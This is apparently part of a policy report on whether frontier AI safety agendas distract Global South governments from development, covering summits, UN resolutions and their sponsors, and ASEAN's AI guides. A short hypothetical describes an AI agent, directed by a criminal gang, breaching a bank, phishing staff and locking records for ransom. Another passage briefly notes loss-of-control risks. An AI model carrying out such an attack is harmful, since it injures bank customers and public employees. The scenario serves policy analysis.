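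This is good evidence against the idea that a frightening story makes people forget about biased software or lost jobs. The claim about governments is harder to test this way because the main results come from rating scales. A person can report more worry about everything at once, but a ministry that assigns its only AI lawyer to one subject takes her off another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people attribute human traits to AI, notes that the experiments do not establish what happens to institutions' agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

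The results may not carry over to poorer countries either. American and British newspapers had covered AI bias and job losses for years, so five headlines were unlikely to change what participants already believed. In a country where most people have heard little about AI, a dramatic story might have a larger effect, or almost none if readers saw it as a foreign concern. The immediate harms in the study, such as misinformation and bias, also came from rich countries' debates. Nobody asked participants whether stories about extinction made them care less about access to electricity or computing power, which is closer to what African and Asian ministers mean by distraction.

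### Rules on open models, chips and licences

Countries that came late to AI rarely train large models from scratch. They adapt models released by others, using chips they did not design. If safety rules restricted the release of models, limited chip sales or required an expensive licence, the countries that did least to create the danger would lose their cheapest way into the technology.

Grace Chege, a research scholar at the ILINA Program, came close to this position at the Brookings webinar. She said African developers had used openly shared models to build tools for health and education. Openness also helps safety, because outsiders can inspect a model and hold its maker to account. But companies alone decide which parts of a model to release and to whom, and she expected leading AI countries to withhold more information about advanced models in the name of national security and competition.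 African countries could also suffer for siding with the wrong partner.

Participants at Bletchley already disagreed about open models. According to ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides*, one discussion group worried that open release of AI could be a major risk, while Wu Zhaohui, China's vice-minister of science and technology, called for more open-source development and wider public access.

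The argument for restricting open models is serious, since nobody can recall a model after release and the harm could fall on the Global South too. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025) tries to satisfy both sides. It collects proposals from a workshop of experts from the Global North and South and addresses them to India as host of the 2026 summit.

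One proposal is shared public infrastructure for AI, modelled on India's digital payments system. It would offer basic models that need little computing power, datasets in many languages and open interfaces that countries could adapt for farming or health. India could host the first hub on its state supercomputers and give partner countries computing credits. Another proposal borrows from medicine, where companies have pooled patents and varied their licence terms so that poorer countries could afford drugs. The workshop wanted similar arrangements for AI techniques and for companies' closed models, with safeguards against dangerous proliferation.

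These ideas would work well for a crop-advice model or a Yoruba speech dataset. They are less useful for a model that could help both a hospital in Lagos and someone designing a pathogen. A responsible licence restrains the hospital, which would have behaved well anyway, but does not stop the person designing the pathogen. The AI Now Institute also warns of "openwashing", in which companies call a model open while users still depend on them for the rest of the technology. Google Pay and Walmart's PhonePe now dominate India's open payments protocol, on which the Oxford proposal is based.

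The summit texts have not kept latecomers out of AI development, since neither the Bletchley Declaration nor the Seoul statement limits the release of open models or the sale of chips. Craig Ramlal of the University of the West Indies, who served on the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, told the Brookings webinar that the Caribbean had little access to advanced processors because of global shortages, and listed power cuts and unstable internet among the region's other obstacles. These supply and infrastructure problems would exist even without the debate over extinction risk.

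American export policy gives the fear more support. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule that would have capped sales of advanced AI chips to most of the world, including Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria, while exempting 18 close allies and partners. The rule was meant mainly to keep advanced chips from China and preserve the American lead, although officials also cited weapons and cyberattacks. It placed no controls on open-weight models. In May 2025, days before most of the rule was due to apply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. The episode shows how quickly a powerful state can sort countries into tiers without asking them, though it does not show that safety rules block development. A safety argument would make such a decision easier to defend.

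### Harms already under way

The claim that the agenda leaves out present harms has become more precise since 2023. In *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, Orembo (2026) separates model risks, which come from what an AI system can do, from deployment risks, which come from how institutions use it and on whom. Liz Orembo works for Research ICT Africa and sits on the technical committee developing Kenya's AI policy. She calls the fears about biological weapons, cyber operations and loss of control legitimate. But she objects that safety institutes test for those things while many of the harms Africans experience come from deployment, so a model can pass every frontier safety test and still harm people in Nairobi.

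Her examples include credit scoring that shuts out informal workers, digital identity schemes that citizens cannot refuse, and welfare systems that allow no appeal. She also cites the UN's scientific panel on AI, which reported that machine translation had mistranslated antibiotics as insecticides. Tests of frontier models seldom catch such mistakes because the tests seldom include the languages in which they occur.

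Kenyan officials have named similar priorities. Philip Thigo, the country's special envoy on technology, called excessive dependence on AI the "number one risk" in Capital FM's *Government Warns Against ‘Outsourcing Our Brains’ to AI*, and identified human agency, child safety and exclusion as the areas needing attention. The AI Now Institute objects that the summits' formal undertakings cover a narrow band of future risks and give much less attention to labour, competition and children's safety online. It adds that workers in the Global South label the data and moderate the content on which AI depends.

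Maia Levy Daniel of the Trust and Safety Foundation told the Brookings webinar that Spanish has no perfect translation of "AI safety". She said Latin America's AI bills mostly deal with bias, transparency, privacy and human oversight and, apart from Brazil's, rarely explain how companies should comply.

The summits did address present harms. The Bletchley Declaration covers bias and privacy. PBS's *Nations pledge to work together to contain catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence* reported that the US vice-president, Kamala Harris, spoke in London during the summit about a pensioner who lost his health cover because of a faulty algorithm and a woman threatened with deepfake photographs. She said these harms "to many people also feel existential". Orembo's criticism still stands, because it concerns what governments built after the speeches. They built institutes to test models, few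 of them in the Global South.

A common reply is that safety helps development. *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries* (Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan, 2025) argues that people adopt technology they trust and that investors prefer countries with clear, stable rules. Its main example is M-PESA, the Kenyan mobile money service, whose spread it attributes to users' trust in the service's institutional backing and security. The paper also contrasts the Philippines' Bataan nuclear plant, which cost more than $2 billion and never operated, with the International Atomic Energy Agency's practice of building safety standards into its help for countries that want nuclear power. It treats Bataan as a warning about ignoring local conditions.

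M-PESA users wanted their money to arrive and not be stolen, which is safety in the everyday sense that Thigo and Orembo have in mind. The example does not support the conclusion they need, that a Kenyan shopkeeper gains when a laboratory in London checks whether a model can help make a virus. M-PESA also brought new dangers. *Bridging the International AI Governance Divide* (Podar, Baffour and colleagues, 2025) cites research that M-PESA lifted 194,000 Kenyan households out of poverty, but also notes fraud, opaque pricing and the concentration of power in a few companies.

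Podar and his co-authors, young campaigners mostly from Global South countries, do not think the two kinds of safety compete. They want rich countries to help set up AI safety institutes in the Global South, starting with a feasibility study within six months. They also want human-rights assessments before AI systems go into use, and tests for language and cultural bias. One institute could in principle do all of this, but its director would have to decide which test to run first.

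The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative answers Orembo's complaint more directly. It proposes that experts from the Global Majority lead a review of AI's effects after deployment. The review would resemble the *International AI Safety Report* but would start from local harms such as biometric surveillance, disinformation and exploitative data labelling, and would also record benefits. This would help both sides, because although present harms may be certain in general, few people have measured them country by country. A minister who wants to put them ahead of frontier risk therefore often has little more than anecdotes to show the finance ministry.

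### Who sets the agenda and who profits

Some critics think the distraction benefits the companies that the safety agenda is supposed to restrain. Firms that build frontier models warn that their products could be enormously dangerous. On this view, the warnings attract investors by making the products sound powerful, and they help the firms get included when governments discuss rules. The firms then offer voluntary promises, or support rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to meet.

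On the second day at Bletchley, Amba Kak, who heads the AI Now Institute, warned government leaders and company executives of "further entrenching the dominance of a handful of private actors" (Kak 2023, *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2*). *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* makes a harsher argument, that the fears of wealthy Northern parties bring more capital into the digital economy while those parties remain "ignorant of actual suffering".

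Officials from the Global South have tended to complain about who holds power rather than about motives. At the UN dialogue in Geneva in July 2026, according to Orembo, a Pakistani delegate said that a small group of countries and companies was writing the safety standards. Costa Rica's science minister said that concentrated AI infrastructure also concentrates the evidence about its risks. Her point is more original, and it would hold even if every company were honest.

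The claim about motives has two weaknesses. Swoboda and colleagues point out that academics, politicians and civil society figures also signed the best-known public statement on extinction risk, and most of them held no shares that could gain from the warning. The more basic weakness is that a warning can be true even if a company profits from it.

Technology executives may have a reason to play up the dangers of AI, but a minister who hopes to attract a data centre has a reason to play them down. The AI Now Institute notes that governments in the Global South advertise their populations to technology companies as customers, sources of data and a way to grow.

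Experts worry about both corporate power and catastrophic misuse. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed international experts on which three of 24 AI risks worried them most for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks ranked first, chosen by 26.8%, and the centralisation of power ranked second, chosen by 23.5%. Fewer than a third of the experts chose any one risk, so a government that ranks the dangers differently from the summit hosts is hardly out of line with expert opinion.

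Critics who distrust those setting the agenda can stay away or demand a bigger part in it. *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions*, from the British research centre GovAI, argues for including these countries early. AI capabilities spread as development becomes cheaper, it argues, so rules that bind only today's leaders in AI will eventually fail. Podar and colleagues fear that AI companies could exploit weak regulation as rich countries did in the 1980s and 1990s, when they shipped toxic waste to places with weak environmental laws. Governments responded by agreeing the Basel Convention to control the trade.

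Global South states may miss safety summits because they are not invited, have too few staff, or find that the agenda does not reflect their concerns. A host can fix the first problem by inviting them, but fixing the second takes years of funding. Only the third reason supports the view that extinction risk distracts from development.

### An attack on a bank in a small state

The two sides would interpret the same event differently. Suppose a criminal gang gives an agent built on a frontier model a single instruction to break into the largest bank in a country of five million people and lock its records until somebody pays. The agent finds an old, unpatched server and writes the code to get in. It sends a few employees fluent messages in the local language that trick them into giving up their passwords. By morning the cash machines are down and thousands of public employees have not received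 their salaries.

Someone who regards frontier safety as a distraction would point out that the bank's server lacked updates and usable backups, and that the country's regulator had no one who could have spotted the problem. Human gangs exploit the same failings. Wiaterek and colleagues cite the 2022 ransomware attack on Costa Rica, which happened before ChatGPT was released. It hit more than 20 government agencies, led to a national emergency and cost about 2.4% of annual GDP. (Their other figure, that cybercrime cost African nations 10% of GDP, or $4.12 billion, in 2021, cannot be right, because it implies a combined GDP of about $41 billion and Africa's is many times larger.) On this view, the government should spend on updates, backups and inspectors, because testing models abroad would not have got the salaries paid.

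Someone who takes frontier risk seriously will accept most of that but point to what the agent changes. A gang used to need skilled hackers, which limited how many banks it could attack. With capable agents, it could attack every bank in the region on the same night, and the banks would still have the same few overworked defenders. A small state can do little to control the agents. Abungu and colleagues argue that domestic bans on online AI have limited use because people can get round them with virtual private networks and the data centres may be in another jurisdiction. The developer, however, can train the model to refuse, watch for misuse and close the gang's account.

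At the Brookings webinar, Jam Kraprayoon of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy proposed a middle course for Southeast Asia. He said scam centres in countries such as Myanmar and Cambodia already involve hundreds of thousands of people, and AI could make them more effective. He wanted developers to use local knowledge of how criminals operate in their cyber tests, and to build safeguards that work in less common languages. He also wanted companies and Western governments to share smaller models, specialised defensive tools and computing credits, because the region could not afford them otherwise. His plan would provide some of the bank's defences and make the agent harder to misuse.

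If a bank has no backups, the first money should go to backups, and the distraction argument is right about that order of spending. The argument is less helpful once the basics are in place, because a better-run bank still faces attackers whose abilities depend on decisions made in California or Beijing.

The dispute is hardest to settle if the gang used an open-weight model. No developer could then have closed the gang's account, and a rule against releasing such a model might have prevented the attack. But the bank's small security team might have used the same free model to find the old server first. Whether attackers or defenders gain more may change with each release.

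A loss at one bank in a small country is minor relative to the world economy and might fall below a global risk threshold, but it could be a national emergency for that country. At Seoul, ministers agreed to work on thresholds for severe risk. Small states have good reason to ask for thresholds based on harm relative to the size of the affected country.

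## The UN General Assembly resolutions on AI of 2024

Fewer than thirty countries attended each of the Bletchley and Seoul summits, all by invitation. The UN General Assembly, where all 193 member states have a seat, adopted two resolutions on AI in 2024. The United States led the first, resolution 78/265 on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, adopted on 21 March. China led the second, resolution 78/311 on capacity-building, adopted on 1 July. Both cover only civilian AI. They do not bind governments, but they give later negotiators wording that no state has blocked.

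### The American text

The United States and 54 other countries tabled the first draft of the UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024) on 11 March. In the resolution's opening decision, the Assembly resolves to bridge the "digital divides between and within countries", including the divide in AI.

The Assembly defined safe, secure and trustworthy AI much more broadly than Bletchley had defined safety, which there mostly meant preventing serious harm from frontier models. Under the Assembly's definition, AI systems must be reliable, explainable, ethical, inclusive, respectful of privacy and human rights, and "sustainable development oriented". A government interested only in development could support safe AI in this sense without taking a view on catastrophic risk.

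The fourth paragraph offers the most to poorer countries. The Assembly calls on states to help them with finance, technical skills, technology transfer and access to data and computing resources. The transfers are to take place "on mutually agreed terms", so a company that owns a technology can still set the price or refuse to share it. The paragraph does not specify how much funding should be given or who should provide it.

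The strongest restriction is in the fifth paragraph, where the Assembly calls on states not to use AI systems that cannot comply with international human rights law or that pose undue risks to human rights. This applies more obviously to mass surveillance than to a chatbot that could help someone make a virus.

The sixth paragraph lists seventeen measures that the Assembly encourages states to take "where appropriate" and in line with their own priorities. Some resemble the work of an AI safety institute, such as finding, testing for and reducing risks before deployment, letting users and outsiders report faults and misuse afterwards, and investing in security. Others concern watermarks on AI-generated content, bias, copyright, the languages in training data, and job losses in developing countries.

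The resolution comes closest to catastrophic risk in one clause of its preamble. The Assembly warns that misused AI could slow development, widen divides, reinforce bias and undercut rights, and adds that such misuse could "increase the potential risk for accidents and compound threats from malicious actors". The clause mentions two of the three routes to catastrophe, accident and misuse, but does not indicate how large the harm might be. The resolution does not mention biological weapons or loss of control. It refers to "advanced" AI systems once, in a line about sharing information, and does not cite the Bletchley Declaration, which the United States had endorsed less than five months earlier.

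The American representative used stronger language when she introduced the draft. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good*, she noted the "many existential challenges" of AI and said that the world must "govern this technology rather than have it govern us". She then described the danger of AI-generated content in an election year. She also said that her country had worked with more than 120 others on the wording. Having to satisfy so many governments may explain why the text is milder than her speech, but the negotiations were private, so it is unclear whether the United States proposed stronger wording or whether any state objected to it.

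### The Chinese text

China's resolution, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), is shorter and deals only with capacity-building. It expresses concern that the AI divide is widening and that developing countries may be "further left behind". It also describes ending poverty as the greatest global challenge for sustainable development. A minister who thought extinction risk distracted from development could cite that line, which no UN member blocked.

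The Assembly encourages states to write capacity-building into their national plans and asks the international community for more finance and technical help. It says that developed countries, and developing countries that are able to, should offer training, policy exchanges, joint research laboratories and AI capacity-building centres. The laboratories are explicitly voluntary. The Assembly also asks the Secretary-General to report, "within existing resources", on the challenges developing countries face in building AI capacity. The report was due at the Assembly's eightieth session, which began in September 2025.

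The resolution covers risk even more briefly than the American one. States recognise that misused AI "could pose potential risks and challenges" but don't list any there, though a later paragraph mentions algorithmic bias. The Assembly notes the benefits and potential risks of open models, which matter so much to countries that came late to AI, and encourages states to weigh both when they expand the use of open-source AI. Neither resolution would restrict the release of such models.

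The preamble of China's resolution reaffirms the American one, and China did not present the two as rivals. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, described the earlier measure as "more general" and his own as focused on capacity-building, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support*. He thanked the United States for its positive role but, on the same occasion, strongly criticised a proposed US Treasury rule that would restrict American investment in Chinese AI. China could use some of the resolution's wording in such disputes. In it, states note with concern that actions inconsistent with international law could hinder the development of AI, and they call for a non-discriminatory business environment. Neither passage names a country, and the American text contains the same phrase about business.

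The South Centre (2024), a research organisation run by developing countries, read the Chinese resolution as an attempt to make AI ethical, equitable and beneficial to all. China and Zambia later hosted a high-level meeting on AI capacity-building. The United Nations' *High-level Meeting on International Cooperation on Capacity-building of Artificial Intelligence* lists the meeting's aims as helping states understand AI, bridging the divides and sharing the benefits equally, and does not include catastrophic risk among them.

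### Counting the sponsors

According to its official records, the UN General Assembly adopted both the American and the Chinese resolutions without a vote. The only country-by-country record is therefore each resolution's list of sponsors, the states that had put their names to the draft by the time it was adopted.

According to the UN General Assembly's record, the American draft had 123 sponsors, 55 at tabling and 68 more by adoption. The Chinese draft had 143, 28 at tabling and 115 more by adoption. (A few countries appear in both the early and the late list for the same draft, so adding up the names gives slightly higher totals.) Of the member states, 104 sponsored both texts, 19 only the American one, 39 only the Chinese one, and 31 neither.

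The next table covers 125 UN members in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, the Middle East and developing Asia, including Singapore and the Central Asian republics. It leaves out China and Türkiye, which some definitions of the Global South include. Both countries sponsored the two resolutions.

| Region | Both texts | American only | Chinese only | Neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 20 | 2 | 19 | 13 | 54 |
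| Latin America and the Caribbean | 9 | 6 | 9 | 9 | 33 |
| Asia and the Middle East | 25 | 3 | 8 | 2 | 38 |
| Total | 54 | 11 | 36 | 24 | 125 |

Ninety of these states (72%) sponsored the Chinese text and 65 (52%) the American one. Africa accounted for most of the gap, with 39 sponsors for the Chinese text and 22 for the American. In Latin America and the Caribbean the numbers were close, at 18 and 15.

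Of the six large states in the next table, Brazil, Kenya and South Africa backed the American draft from the start and the Chinese one later. Indonesia and Nigeria did the reverse. India is the only one of the six that did not sponsor both.

| Country | American text (78/265) | Chinese text (78/311) |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | At tabling | Later, by adoption |
| India | Later, by adoption | Did not sponsor |
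| Indonesia | Later, by adoption | At tabling |
| Kenya | At tabling | Later, by adoption |
| Nigeria | Later, by adoption | At tabling |
| South Africa | At tabling | Later, by adoption |

### What the count can and cannot prove

The sponsor lists are good evidence that Global South governments wanted a UN discussion of AI and development, since four in five of the 125 states sponsored at least one of the texts. They are also good evidence that most governments did not treat the resolutions as a choice between Washington and Beijing, since 54 states sponsored both. The United States and China also sponsored each other's texts.

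The sponsor lists are almost no evidence of governments' views on catastrophic risk, because neither resolution deals with it. Eleven of the 125 states, counting Singapore, had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration's warning about frontier AI. Eight of them later sponsored both UN resolutions, India and the Philippines sponsored only the American one, and Rwanda sponsored only the Chinese one. Rwanda had not changed its mind about AI risk, since it signed the Seoul statement on severe risks six weeks before the Chinese resolution passed.

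Of the 65 Global South sponsors of the American text, 44 joined after tabling, as did 63 of the 90 sponsors of the Chinese text. A state that joins late risks less, because it knows roughly what the final text will be and how many others support it. Counting only sponsorship at tabling, 17 of the 125 states backed only the American draft, 23 only the Chinese one, and 81 neither. The four that backed both are all African: Equatorial Guinea, Liberia, Sierra Leone and Zambia.

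But countries that signed late were not necessarily reluctant. On 14 March 2024, three days after the draft was tabled, the American ambassador spoke to reporters about it on behalf of more than fifty countries. The United Nations' *Security Council Media Stakeout by Linda Thomas-Greenfield* (2024) lists India and Kenya among them. India was not yet a formal sponsor but was already willing to appear beside the United States in public. Brazil and South Africa were formal sponsors but are missing from that list. The order in which countries became sponsors may therefore depend partly on how fast their foreign ministries clear paperwork.

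Some governments probably decided which resolution to sponsor based more on the country behind it than on its text. Cuba, Iran, Nicaragua, Syria and Venezuela, which were all on poor terms with Washington in 2024, sponsored only the Chinese resolution. India, which has a border dispute with China, and the Philippines, which has a maritime one, did not sponsor it. But Barbados, Ghana, Guyana and Panama also sponsored only the Chinese resolution, although they had good relations with the United States. They may have cared more about capacity-building, or their missions in New York may have missed the March deadline for sponsoring the US resolution.

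The positions of the 24 states that sponsored neither text are the hardest to interpret. Many, such as Grenada, Lesotho and Seychelles, have small missions that must follow hundreds of drafts a year, which may explain their absence. Mexico has a large diplomatic service and signed the Seoul statement, so its absence from both lists needs another explanation, which cannot be found in the lists. All 24 states allowed the resolutions to pass.

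Governments can explain their position when the Assembly adopts a text, but the United Nations' summary of the March meeting includes remarks on AI only from the United States. The clearest statement from the developing countries came more than a year later, when the Assembly was setting up new institutions.

### A vote on military AI

The two resolutions left out military AI, which the Assembly took up separately. In October 2024, 22 countries submitted a draft resolution, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024), to the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee. The sponsors included Brazil, Chile, Kenya, the Philippines and Singapore, along with the United States, Britain and several other European states. India, Indonesia, Nigeria and South Africa were not sponsors at that stage.

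This time the full Assembly held a recorded vote, adopting the text on 24 December 2024 by 159 votes to 2, with 5 abstentions. Russia and North Korea voted against. Russia had sponsored the Chinese resolution in July, so it objected to this subject and text, not to UN work on AI in general.

The vote shows that nearly all Global South states accept a UN discussion of military AI. So few opposed the text or abstained that it is hard to tell from the vote how they differ. The vote is also a poor guide to their views on frontier AI, since a government can worry about drone-targeting software, which may be quite simple, without having any opinion on the large general-purpose models discussed at the summits.

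### From two resolutions to a panel and a dialogue

Neither of the 2024 resolutions created an institution, but in both, states looked ahead to the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on digital technology that they were then negotiating. World leaders adopted the compact in September 2024 as an annex to a broader agreement, the Pact for the Future. In it, they committed to setting up an international scientific panel on AI and starting a global dialogue on AI governance, both of which the Secretary-General's advisory body on AI had also proposed that month.

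The Compact was a political promise, and the Assembly needed another resolution to carry it out. Diplomats spent much of 2025 negotiating how to choose the panel's members and what the dialogue would do. The Assembly adopted the resolution in August 2025, again without a vote. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, the panel would have 40 experts to assess the risks, opportunities and impact of AI. In the dialogue, governments would discuss policy and build consensus, aiming to strengthen AI governance, support the Sustainable Development Goals and close digital divides. The dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026.

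Under the resolution, the Secretary-General proposes the panel's experts after an open call and the Assembly appoints them. They serve in a personal capacity and do not represent their governments. One of the two co-chairs must come from a developing country. The panel reports on the evidence and does not prescribe policy. The appointment procedure is a gain for states outside the small group that discussed model testing at Bletchley, because each has a vote on who assesses the evidence. That is a bigger formal role than advising on the *International AI Safety Report*, but it does not give them access to the models.

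Iraq's delegate spoke for the Group of 77 and China when the resolution passed. He said AI could transform public services, education and health, but only under fair international rules that ensured equitable access and kept divides from widening. He called the full inclusion of developing countries in AI governance "key" and named sovereignty, equity and transparency as the principles to follow. He added that the group's "considerable flexibility" in the negotiations did not mean it was giving up its core priorities, above all capacity-building and meaningful participation.

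The UN summary of his speech does not mention weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. Some members of the group had warned of such dangers elsewhere, so the omission mostly reflects what more than 130 states could agree to say together. It is consistent with the 2024 resolutions, in which risk came second to access. Denmark's delegate, speaking for the European Union, emphasised the panel's scientific independence, which was less prominent in the Iraqi statement.

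The United States could have forced a vote on the resolution but let it pass without one. At the same meeting, it called for a vote on a routine text about cooperation between the UN and the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics. It cast the only vote against that text, while 114 states voted in favour and 19 abstained.

In February 2026, the United States voted against appointing the panel's 40 experts, arguing that the panel went beyond the UN's proper role. The Assembly approved the appointments by 117 votes to 2, with Paraguay joining the United States and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. Paraguay had sponsored the American resolution in 2024 but not the Chinese one, so its vote is consistent with following the United States. Tunisia and Ukraine had sponsored both.

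None of the six countries in the table of sponsors voted against the panel or abstained. This was stronger support than their sponsorship in 2024, because the United States had made its opposition public by the time of the vote. Seventy-two states did not vote. Some delegations would have been absent for ordinary reasons, and a few countries may have wanted to avoid offending the United States, but the tally does not distinguish between the two.

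## Indonesia and ASEAN, 2023 to 2026

Indonesia endorsed both summit texts on frontier AI while also agreeing AI policy with its ASEAN neighbours. The three most relevant ASEAN texts are a guide to AI governance from February 2024, a second guide on generative AI from January 2025, and an October 2025 declaration on a regional safety network. None of them binds governments or companies. Between them, the two guides have a single page on frontier risk, which they list under "future consideration".

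### The guide of February 2024

ASEAN's digital ministers endorsed the *Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* in Singapore, three months after the Bletchley summit. The guide is for organisations that build or use "traditional AI" for non-military purposes (ASEAN, 2024). Traditional AI sorts, predicts or recommends, as a credit-scoring program does, while generative AI produces text, images or code. The leading models that worried governments at Bletchley were generative, so most of the guide was not meant to cover them.

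The guide rests on seven principles:

- Transparency and explainability: people should know when a system uses AI and, where possible, why it reached a decision.
- Fairness and equity: firms should test for bias and correct it.
- Security and safety: systems should withstand attackers, and people should be able to step in before harm occurs.
- Human-centricity: AI should benefit people and should not manipulate them.
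- Privacy and data governance: firms should control who can see and use personal data.
- Accountability and integrity: named people should answer for what a system does.
- Robustness and reliability: a system should cope with errors and unexpected inputs.

The third principle defines safety and security narrowly. Safety means reducing a system's known risks and keeping a way to stop it, and the drafters' example is a self-driving car that injures pedestrians. Security means protecting the AI system itself, for instance from someone who corrupts its training data. Neither covers a criminal using AI to carry out an attack, although the human-centricity principle rules out malicious use in general terms.

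A firm that follows the guide assesses risk in five steps:

1. It states what the system is for and checks this purpose against the principles and its own values.
2. It asks how severe the harm could be, how many people it could affect and how likely it is.
3. It places the system on a grid, with severity on one axis and probability on the other. Relevant factors include damage to lives, livelihoods, markets or privacy, and whether anyone can undo the harm.
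4. It assigns a risk tier and decides how much control people should keep.
5. It records the assessment for auditors and repeats it as the system changes.

| Risk tier | When it applies | Human role | Closest example in the guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Harm is both mild and unlikely | The system may act alone, but users should know about it | Product recommendations |
| Medium | The grid does not define it | People supervise or decide, depending on the industry | A car that drives itself while the driver watches |
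| High | Harm is severe, likely or both | People generally make the final decision | Prediction of a patient's illness |

Suppose a bank in Jakarta wants to use AI to screen loan applications. A family wrongly refused a loan could lose its livelihood, so the system belongs in the high tier and a loan officer should make each decision. The guide warns that an officer who has approved hundreds of good recommendations may stop checking them.

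The method's four-box grid leaves no box for the medium tier, because three of the boxes involve severe or likely harm and so fall in the high tier. Taken literally, the method would require as much human control over a chatbot that often gave the wrong opening hours as over a system for diagnosing cancer, though firms presumably use their judgement.

The guide's method is sensible for a bank, but it would not catch a catastrophic risk. The bank assesses what could go wrong in its own use of a model. It cannot judge whether the same model would help a stranger design a pathogen, and it has no reason to try. If a developer abroad withholds information, the guide advises the bank to weigh that gap before using the product. The bank can then refuse the model, but it remains available to others.

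Governments can apply the same method to their own systems. In Singapore, civil servants may experiment freely with products built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. They need approval from a central group before testing a product with people outside the development team, and again before releasing it to all intended users. The guide's other advice to governments is mostly about growth: train workers, open up public data, fund research and start-ups, and teach citizens about AI's risks. The closest this advice comes to oversight is a "sandbox", where researchers try out products in a controlled setting while officials check that they comply with regulations.

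Adoption of ASEAN's guide is voluntary, and the guide does not override national law. It lists six risks of generative AI, none of them catastrophic: mistakes that people trust because the system seems human, disinformation, deepfakes and fraud, copyright infringement, leaks of private data, and bias. ASEAN left the details to a second guide.

### The generative AI guide of January 2025

ASEAN (2025) published the *Expanded ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics – Generative AI* eleven months later. It covers the same six risks and recommends regional action in nine areas: accountability, data, development and deployment, incident reporting, testing, security, labelling of AI-generated content, safety research, and AI for the public good.

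It also has a page that lists three frontier risks. People could use AI to obtain dangerous information, such as how to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or to carry out effective cyberattacks. AI could escape human control, although the page reports a "broad consensus" that the technology of the time could not do this. In the longer term, AI agents that improve themselves could pursue goals that harm people. These risks are close to the misuse and loss-of-control routes that ministers had described at Seoul. The page then covers jobs, privacy, energy and water, and ends with a call for more research.

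The drafters explained the postponement by saying that frontier risks were "not widespread in ASEAN at this time". That is a good reason to address deepfakes first but a poor reason to postpone work on misuse, because the attacker and the model could both be outside ASEAN.

The recommendations return to frontier risk mainly under security, where the examples are AI-written phishing messages and code. ASEAN's suggested role in safety and alignment research is to bring researchers together and help national safety institutes share their work. The sources listed include the Seoul Declaration and the interim edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, but the recommendations do not adopt the plan made in Seoul to set thresholds for severe risks, which Indonesia, the Philippines and Singapore had agreed to.

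The testing proposals are more useful to these countries than the page on frontier risks. ASEAN suggests common regional benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) in Southeast Asian languages and suited to local cultures. Singapore already has a free toolkit, Project Moonshot, that runs such tests and automated attempts to provoke a model into harmful answers. A ministry with a few engineers could use it, but not to judge whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

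The guide's case studies show how far the region's developers are from the frontier. Thailand is spending about $3 million on ThaiLLM, an open model for the Thai language. The Vietnamese company VinAI trained PhoGPT on 102 billion words of Vietnamese text, using relatively few processors. Most ASEAN governments are therefore buyers of frontier AI. This helps explain why the guide's recommendations begin with shared responsibility, an idea from cloud computing that divides duties between a supplier and its customer, and give far less prominence to catastrophic risk.

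### Who shaped the guides

Singapore had the most visible influence. *The ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics*, an entry in the project database of the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU), records that Singapore led the work on the first guide. The guide's grid, three levels of human involvement and four framework headings closely follow the Model AI Governance Framework that Singapore published for its own companies in 2020.

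Companies also commented. Reuters reported in October 2023 that officials had sent a confidential draft to firms including Meta, IBM and Google. It also reported that European officials had toured Asia urging governments to follow the EU's approach, which became the binding AI Act. ASEAN did not follow it. CDOTrends' *Can AI Be Good?* (2024), a trade press article, described several years of consultation among policymakers, companies and technical experts.

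According to the second guide, its drafters consulted experts from Accenture, a consulting firm that sells AI services in the region. Accenture's internal AI programme is one of the guide's four case studies, and the firm supplied the estimate that generative AI could be worth nearly S$6 trillion to the Asia-Pacific region. The reading list includes papers by Google, Meta and Microsoft, as well as the EU's AI Act, China's Global AI Governance Initiative and the two UN resolutions of 2024.

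*ASEAN Working Group on AI Governance*, a page by Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, lists the United States, China, the EU, Microsoft and Google among the group's partners. All of them had an interest in ASEAN's guide on AI governance and ethics. Business groups were pleased with it, and the US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN Releases Regional Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* praised its view of AI as "pragmatic as opposed to fear-based". Lobbying may have reinforced ASEAN's light-touch approach but is unlikely to have created it, because Singapore had favoured voluntary rules for years before ASEAN took up the subject, and asking companies to comment on a draft is ordinary practice.

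### Why the texts are voluntary

The ASEAN Charter bases decisions on consultation and consensus, so a single reluctant member can delay a text. The members range from Singapore, one of the world's richest countries, to Laos and Myanmar, which have few staff to enforce technical rules. A voluntary guide lets Singapore draft detailed provisions without obliging Laos to follow them. ASEAN also has no regulator, so even a binding rule would depend on national ministries for enforcement.

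Consensus makes binding agreements harder to reach but does not prevent them. In 1995 all ten Southeast Asian states signed a binding treaty that made the region a nuclear-weapon-free zone. They gave up little because none of them had such weapons. ASEAN has now negotiated a Digital Economy Framework Agreement, which its secretary-general calls legally binding and which members are due to sign in November 2026. The agreement is meant to make trade easier for all of them.

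No company in the region builds frontier models, so a binding ASEAN text restricting their development would, like the nuclear treaty, burden nobody at home. ASEAN has not tried to write one, which suggests that the subject ranks low among its priorities, and procedure alone does not explain the lack of a text.

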